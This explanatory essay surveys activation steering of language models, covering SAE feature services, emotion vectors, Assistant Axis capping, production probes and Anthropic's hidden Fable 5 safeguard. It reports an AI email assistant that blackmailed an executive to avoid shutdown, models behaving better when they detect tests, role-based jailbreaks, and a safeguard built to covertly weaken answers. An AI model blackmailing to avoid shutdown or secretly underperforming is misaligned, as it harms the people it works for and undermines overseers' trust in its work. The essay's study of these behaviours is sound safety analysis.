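An SAE's directions are specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. When a company replaces the model, someone has to train a new SAE, label its features, and find steering strengths that work again. Nobody has publicly given this as a reason for abandoning steering, so its role is an inference, but Ho's sales case supports it. He noticed that customers preferred to improve their prompts and move quickly to newer models instead of investing in fine-tuning. He meant this as an argument against fine-tuning, but a customer who wants to switch models quickly has the same reason to avoid steering, since a prompt usually needs only some editing after a switch.

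Collecting the data is easier than it used to be. Goodfire says larger models need more data for a useful SAE, but it also says it gathered three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The choice of data also matters. When Goodfire trained SAEs for Llama 3 8B on ordinary web text, they produced interesting features that didn't carry over well to chat, so it used a million real conversations instead.

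Even a finished dictionary has gaps. Goodfire says its SAEs capture only a fraction of what the model computes, and that early evidence suggests larger SAEs alone won't solve this. It also found that dictionaries with fewer features were better for steering, but these are less likely to contain the feature a customer wants.

Bissell also said that an SAE might have no single feature for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Even if it did, turning that feature down could make the model worse at creative writing. If developers already know which behaviour they want to change, he said, it's often better to target it directly, for instance with a probe. His argument is against steering with SAE features and doesn't address steering vectors made from examples.

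### The cost of running it

Serving costs are a weaker explanation. In its launch post, Goodfire claimed that Ember could turn up a refusal feature when it detected an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, without affecting performance, speed or cost. The post gave no cost figures, but the cost claim is plausible for clamping. At a width of 8,192, reading a feature's current value and adding the right amount of its direction takes about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion to run a model with 70 billion parameters.

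Showing developers which features are active, however, would take a lot of computation. With a dictionary like the one that contains the bridge feature, computing all 34 million values would take about 275 billion multiplications per token at that width, almost four times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model itself. A company could reduce this by using a smaller dictionary or by running the full one only while developers are choosing features.

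Steering might also interfere with prompt caching, a common way to save money by storing a model's calculations for long prompts that customers use repeatedly. Anthropic (2024) introduced prompt caching that August and said it could cut waiting times by up to 80%. If steering applies to the prompt as well as the reply, it changes the stored results in every layer after the intervention, so each steering setting needs its own copy. All of this is inference from how the models work, and neither company has said that serving costs were too high.

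### Giving outsiders the controls

Both companies took precautions against misuse, a risk Anthropic had seen in its scam-email experiment. Goodfire filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. It also removed features linked to harmful content, but let safety researchers apply to study them. The removed features made up about 30% of its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of the one for Llama 3.3 70B, although those figures include dead features.

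Removing features with harmful labels wouldn't eliminate the risk, because the side effects on refusals that Li and colleagues found suggest that a feature with a harmless label could still make a model less safe. Access to features could also reveal something about how a proprietary model works, and Anthropic had kept even Sonnet's size secret. These concerns probably made Anthropic cautious. It prefers to operate its controls itself, as with the Claude Fable 5 safeguards that drew sharp criticism from AI researchers (Fortune, 2026).

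But this can't be the general explanation. Anyone can download and alter the Llama models, so Goodfire was exposing much less than Anthropic would have, and it still gave up its service.

### Could it still become a product?

The case for feature steering is that the early services used a crude version of it. Arad and colleagues got better results by choosing features for their effect on the output, and Herbster and colleagues often preserved more of a model's abilities by steering only the tokens that needed it. A service that combined these methods could avoid many poor features and leave most ordinary text unsteered.

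Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, thinks the direction of the push was also wrong. In *Thinking in Silico*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled that Ember's features often had a narrow "sweet spot" of steering strength, with no visible effect below it and gibberish above it. He thinks this happens because models arrange related concepts along curves, while ordinary steering moves in a straight line.

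His example is the days of the week, which models represent roughly as a circle. Suppose the circle is perfect, with a radius of 1 and the seven days evenly spaced, and someone steers from Monday towards Friday by adding the difference between the two:

| Share of the difference added | Distance from the centre of the circle |
|---|---|
| None | 1 (Monday) |
| Half | 0.22 |
| All | 1 (Friday) |
| Twice | 2.93 |

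Adding half the difference puts the activation near the middle of the circle, where there is no day. Adding twice the difference puts it nearly three times as far from the center as any real day. Only a strength close to 1 produces an activation the model can interpret. Moving the activation along the circle would avoid both problems.

Balsam says steering along curves works far better, and that Goodfire has used it to control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein, which it had struggled to do before. He gave no measurements in the interview, where he was launching a $1,000-a-month research tool, so his claims need independent testing. The method also requires someone to find the right curve first, and it isn't obvious what curve would connect an unrelated topic, such as a pretzel recipe, to the Golden Gate Bridge.

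Model size no longer seems to be the barrier. Bissell steered Kimi K2 live during the *Latent Space* interview, using a feature for Gen Z slang while the model looked for a bug in a large codebase. The slang appeared in its reasoning and its answers, and the model could still use its software tools. Bissell called the setup "pretty fragile behind the scenes", and an audience watching a demonstration can't tell whether steering has made the model worse at finding bugs. He also mentioned more practical features, for conciseness and for the choice of programming language, but a developer can ask the model for those in a prompt.

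Even the people with the most to gain from steering are unsure what they would sell. Deng said that being able to adapt a model almost instantly was clearly valuable, but that it was "not clear what the product is". Balsam called steering "cheating". He considers it excellent proof that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but would rather train a model in which the mechanism works properly from the start.

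Researchers, meanwhile, can still steer open models on Neuronpedia, which also lets them upload steering vectors of their own.

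## How do AI companies steer their large models today?

AI companies mostly steer their large models in research and safety tests. In their products, they have been more willing to read a model's activations than to change them. The main exception may be a safeguard Anthropic launched in June 2026. It made one model less helpful to certain users without telling them, possibly by steering, and Anthropic replaced it within about two days.

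### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's researchers don't rely only on sparse autoencoders to find directions for steering. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a steering vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
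2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

They call the patterns they studied "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply the model feels anything.

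In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. They presented every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices, and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Then they had Claude repeat the choices while they steered it with one emotion vector, only at the tokens that named half of the activities.

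Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the researchers used the usual chess scale, an activity evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". They steered several middle layers at a strength of half the average length of an activation.

The researchers could have predicted these effects without steering the model. Before the intervention, the "blissful" vector was more active for activities that Claude tended to choose (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was more active for those it tended to reject (−0.74). Across the 35 emotions tested, each vector's correlation with Claude's choices closely matched the size and direction of its steering effect. The disclaimer feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied in Qwen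 did not show this match, because turning it up made disclaimers disappear.

One reason for caution is that steering the words for an activity could change how the model interprets the activity, a possibility the researchers examined separately. Another is that some of their other evidence may reveal little about Claude. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether emotions in similar stories could be detected by averaging word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that don't depend on context. This method reproduced most of the evidence that emotion concepts can be read from text, even when the stories never named the emotion. But the paper acknowledges that the method can't explain the steering results, so these are better evidence about the model itself.

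Anthropic also used the vectors to study misbehaviour. In a test that The Decoder describes, an AI email assistant learned that a company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible had a compromising secret. The model used blackmail in 22% of cases. Amplifying a vector for despair raised that rate, and amplifying one for calm lowered it.

Steering a model toward pleasant emotions doesn't always make it behave better. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with negative ones reduced them, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that model's system card (the report on testing and safeguards that a company publishes with a model). Perhaps a vector for fear or guilt also makes a model more careful, but that's a guess. This test and the earlier one involved different models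 and different kinds of misbehaviour, so a developer couldn't safely use the result from one model to choose a setting for the other.

### Steering during safety tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. Researchers can look for this by steering against the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes inhibiting such representations in Mythos 5. It also reports that steering against "grader awareness", the model's representation that its work will be graded, changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

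Steering is much better suited to testing models than to commercial products. In tests, researchers can try several strengths, discard incoherent answers and compare the rest with unsteered ones, and nobody is harmed if the model loses some mathematical ability. Side effects still matter, because a steered model might behave badly only because the steering has damaged it.

### A floor instead of a clamp

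*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of steering for ordinary conversations. Its premise is that a chatbot's usual manner is one of many characters the model could play. A model can drift out of that character, especially when a user confides in it or presses it about its own nature, and it is then more likely to produce something harmful.

To find a direction for this, the researchers had three open models answer 240 questions as 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. They averaged the activations for each character that a model had fully adopted, then subtracted the average of these from the average for the model's normal answers. The result is the Assistant Axis, and a high reading along it means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

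Their intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum for that reading:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here **h** is the residual stream at a token, **v** is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 5 and a token has a reading of 2, the formula adds 3 units of **v** to raise the reading to 5. If the reading is 8, the formula adds nothing, whereas clamping to 5 would lower the reading to 5.

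The cap, which is actually a minimum, leaves much of the model's normal variation unchanged, unlike the clamp on the bridge feature. Herbster and colleagues used a similar method, but theirs moved low readings to a target, while the cap raises them only to the threshold.

Changing one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and set the floor at the 25th percentile of the readings in the researchers' data. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around a model's safeguards. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same overall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers appear to have picked the settings by comparing many on these same tests, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new tests.

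They also replayed whole conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had awakened the model and mentioned worried relatives. Without the cap, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, Qwen hedged about its consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.

None of this shows that capping would work in a commercial product. Lu and colleagues note that they did not test frontier models or models with reasoning training, and they list "productionizing such interventions" as an open challenge.

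One obstacle is that the axis differs between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3 32B. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Two English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378.

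The floor had the same problem. When the threshold was set from English data, the model's average activations were above it for normal English answers, which capping would not change, but below it in all 30 other languages. A company that used the English threshold everywhere would therefore be steering ordinary answers in most languages, and most strongly in those with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues calculated this from average activations, so it is unclear how much worse (or better) the capped answers would be.

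### Reading activations in production

Anthropic has suggested using emotion vectors as a warning system that would flag a spike in desperation before the model acts on it. Instead of steering the model, the vectors would then serve as probes, small classifiers that read activations without changing them. Probes are much closer to everyday use than steering is.

The clearest example is from Google DeepMind, where Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that their findings informed the deployment of such probes in public versions of Gemini. They recorded the model's activations at a middle layer on harmful and harmless prompts, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores each new prompt, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a safeguard.

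The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average, which fails on long texts. As an invented example, suppose that a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each with a score of 6, while every other token scores −1 and the threshold is 0:

| | Prompt of 100 tokens | Prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 (flagged) | −0.99 (missed) |
| Highest score | 6 (flagged) | 6 (flagged) |

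One new design combines several of the highest scores instead of averages, and it worked better on long prompts. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the cases where a probe's result was uncertain, which were about 8% of all cases. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty in these results was large. Probes remain weak against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

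Anthropic has described a similar system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The team tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it classified real traffic but did not act on the results. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The paper calls the system "production-grade", but the shadow deployment only tested it and did not use it as a safeguard.

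Probes take little compute because the model has already computed the activations, whereas a second language model has to process the whole conversation again. Adding a steering vector takes little compute too, so companies' preference for probes has more to do with the kinds of mistakes each method makes. A faulty probe may flag a harmless request or miss a dangerous one, but it doesn't alter the text of the answer as a faulty steering vector does, and a company can have a slower system check its decisions.

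That also makes probes easier to test. Developers mainly need to know how often a probe raises false alarms and how often it misses something. A shadow deployment can measure the false alarms on real traffic without affecting users. To test steering this way, a company would have to generate a second answer to every request and compare the two. It would also have to check abilities that seem unrelated to the change, such as mathematics, which got worse when O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini to refuse more often.

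A probe can also use any pattern that reliably accompanies harmful requests, even if the later layers ignore it. Steering with a direction works only if the later layers respond to it in the intended way, and many of the features in Arad and colleagues' study did not produce that response.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. It did the same for attempts at distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers.

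Anthropic treated requests to help develop frontier language models differently. Willison (2026) copied the passage from the original system card the next day. It announced that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, they would limit its effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". (The last of these means training a small number of weights, as LoRA does.)

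The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

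Accounts that describe the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation are mistaken, because distillation had a separate, visible safeguard. It's also unclear whether Anthropic ever steered Fable 5, because "methods such as" introduces a list of examples and the company may have used only one of them.

In the revised card's section on the model's possible welfare, Anthropic adds that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning a change made while the model was running. That description would fit a steering vector, but it would also fit a small set of extra weights that the company switched on for certain requests.

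According to the same section, early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company tracked the distress with probes as well as outward signs, and found no increase in the version it launched. Steering is hard to sell when it makes a model less capable, but this safeguard is designed to make the model worse at one kind of work, so a loss of ability is acceptable as long as it is the intended one.

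### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction. Fortune reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly. The newsletter writer mkotlikov complained in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the model would "silently sabotage its own performance". Mowshowitz, in the LessWrong forum version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended Anthropic's right to refuse this kind of help for safety or competitive reasons, but called the hidden method a "serious mistake".

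Hiding such a safeguard can make it harder to get around, because someone who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request or disguise its purpose, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may give up. Anthropic's published reason supports restricting the help but doesn't explain why the restriction had to be hidden.

Every detection system makes mistakes. A student or safety researcher whose request resembled frontier development could have received weakened code without any way to find out. They might have blamed themselves or drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment. The 0.03% estimate of how often the safeguard would act doesn't measure how often it would be right when it did.

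Hidden safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure a model. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding, visible safeguards switched Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, and the switching is a likely reason for the gap. If the safeguards had instead weakened the answers without notice, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

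The safeguard originally made a hidden change to the model's capabilities. Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and its changelog records the new version on 11 June. In the company's apps, a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal with a reason unless they have chosen to use a fallback.

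### Compared with Golden Gate Claude

In 2024, people chose to talk to the altered model, saw a warning under its replies, and could go back to ordinary Claude. Fable 5's users had no such choice. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a document of more than 300 pages, but it didn't plan to tell users when they were affected.

One could argue that users agreed to this by accepting terms that ban developing competing models. That might justify refusing to help someone who breaks those terms, but it's a weaker argument for giving that person misleadingly poor help, and it doesn't cover users whom the safeguard flagged by mistake.

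The two interventions also differed in whether people were meant to notice them. Golden Gate Claude worked as a demonstration only if the change was obvious. The hidden safeguard worked best if nobody could distinguish its effects, such as a slightly worse design for a training system, from the model's ordinary limitations.

On 1 September, Anthropic released the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again as one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes extra safeguards on the public version for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Since the June reversal, no company appears to have announced that it steers a large model's activations while the public is using it.
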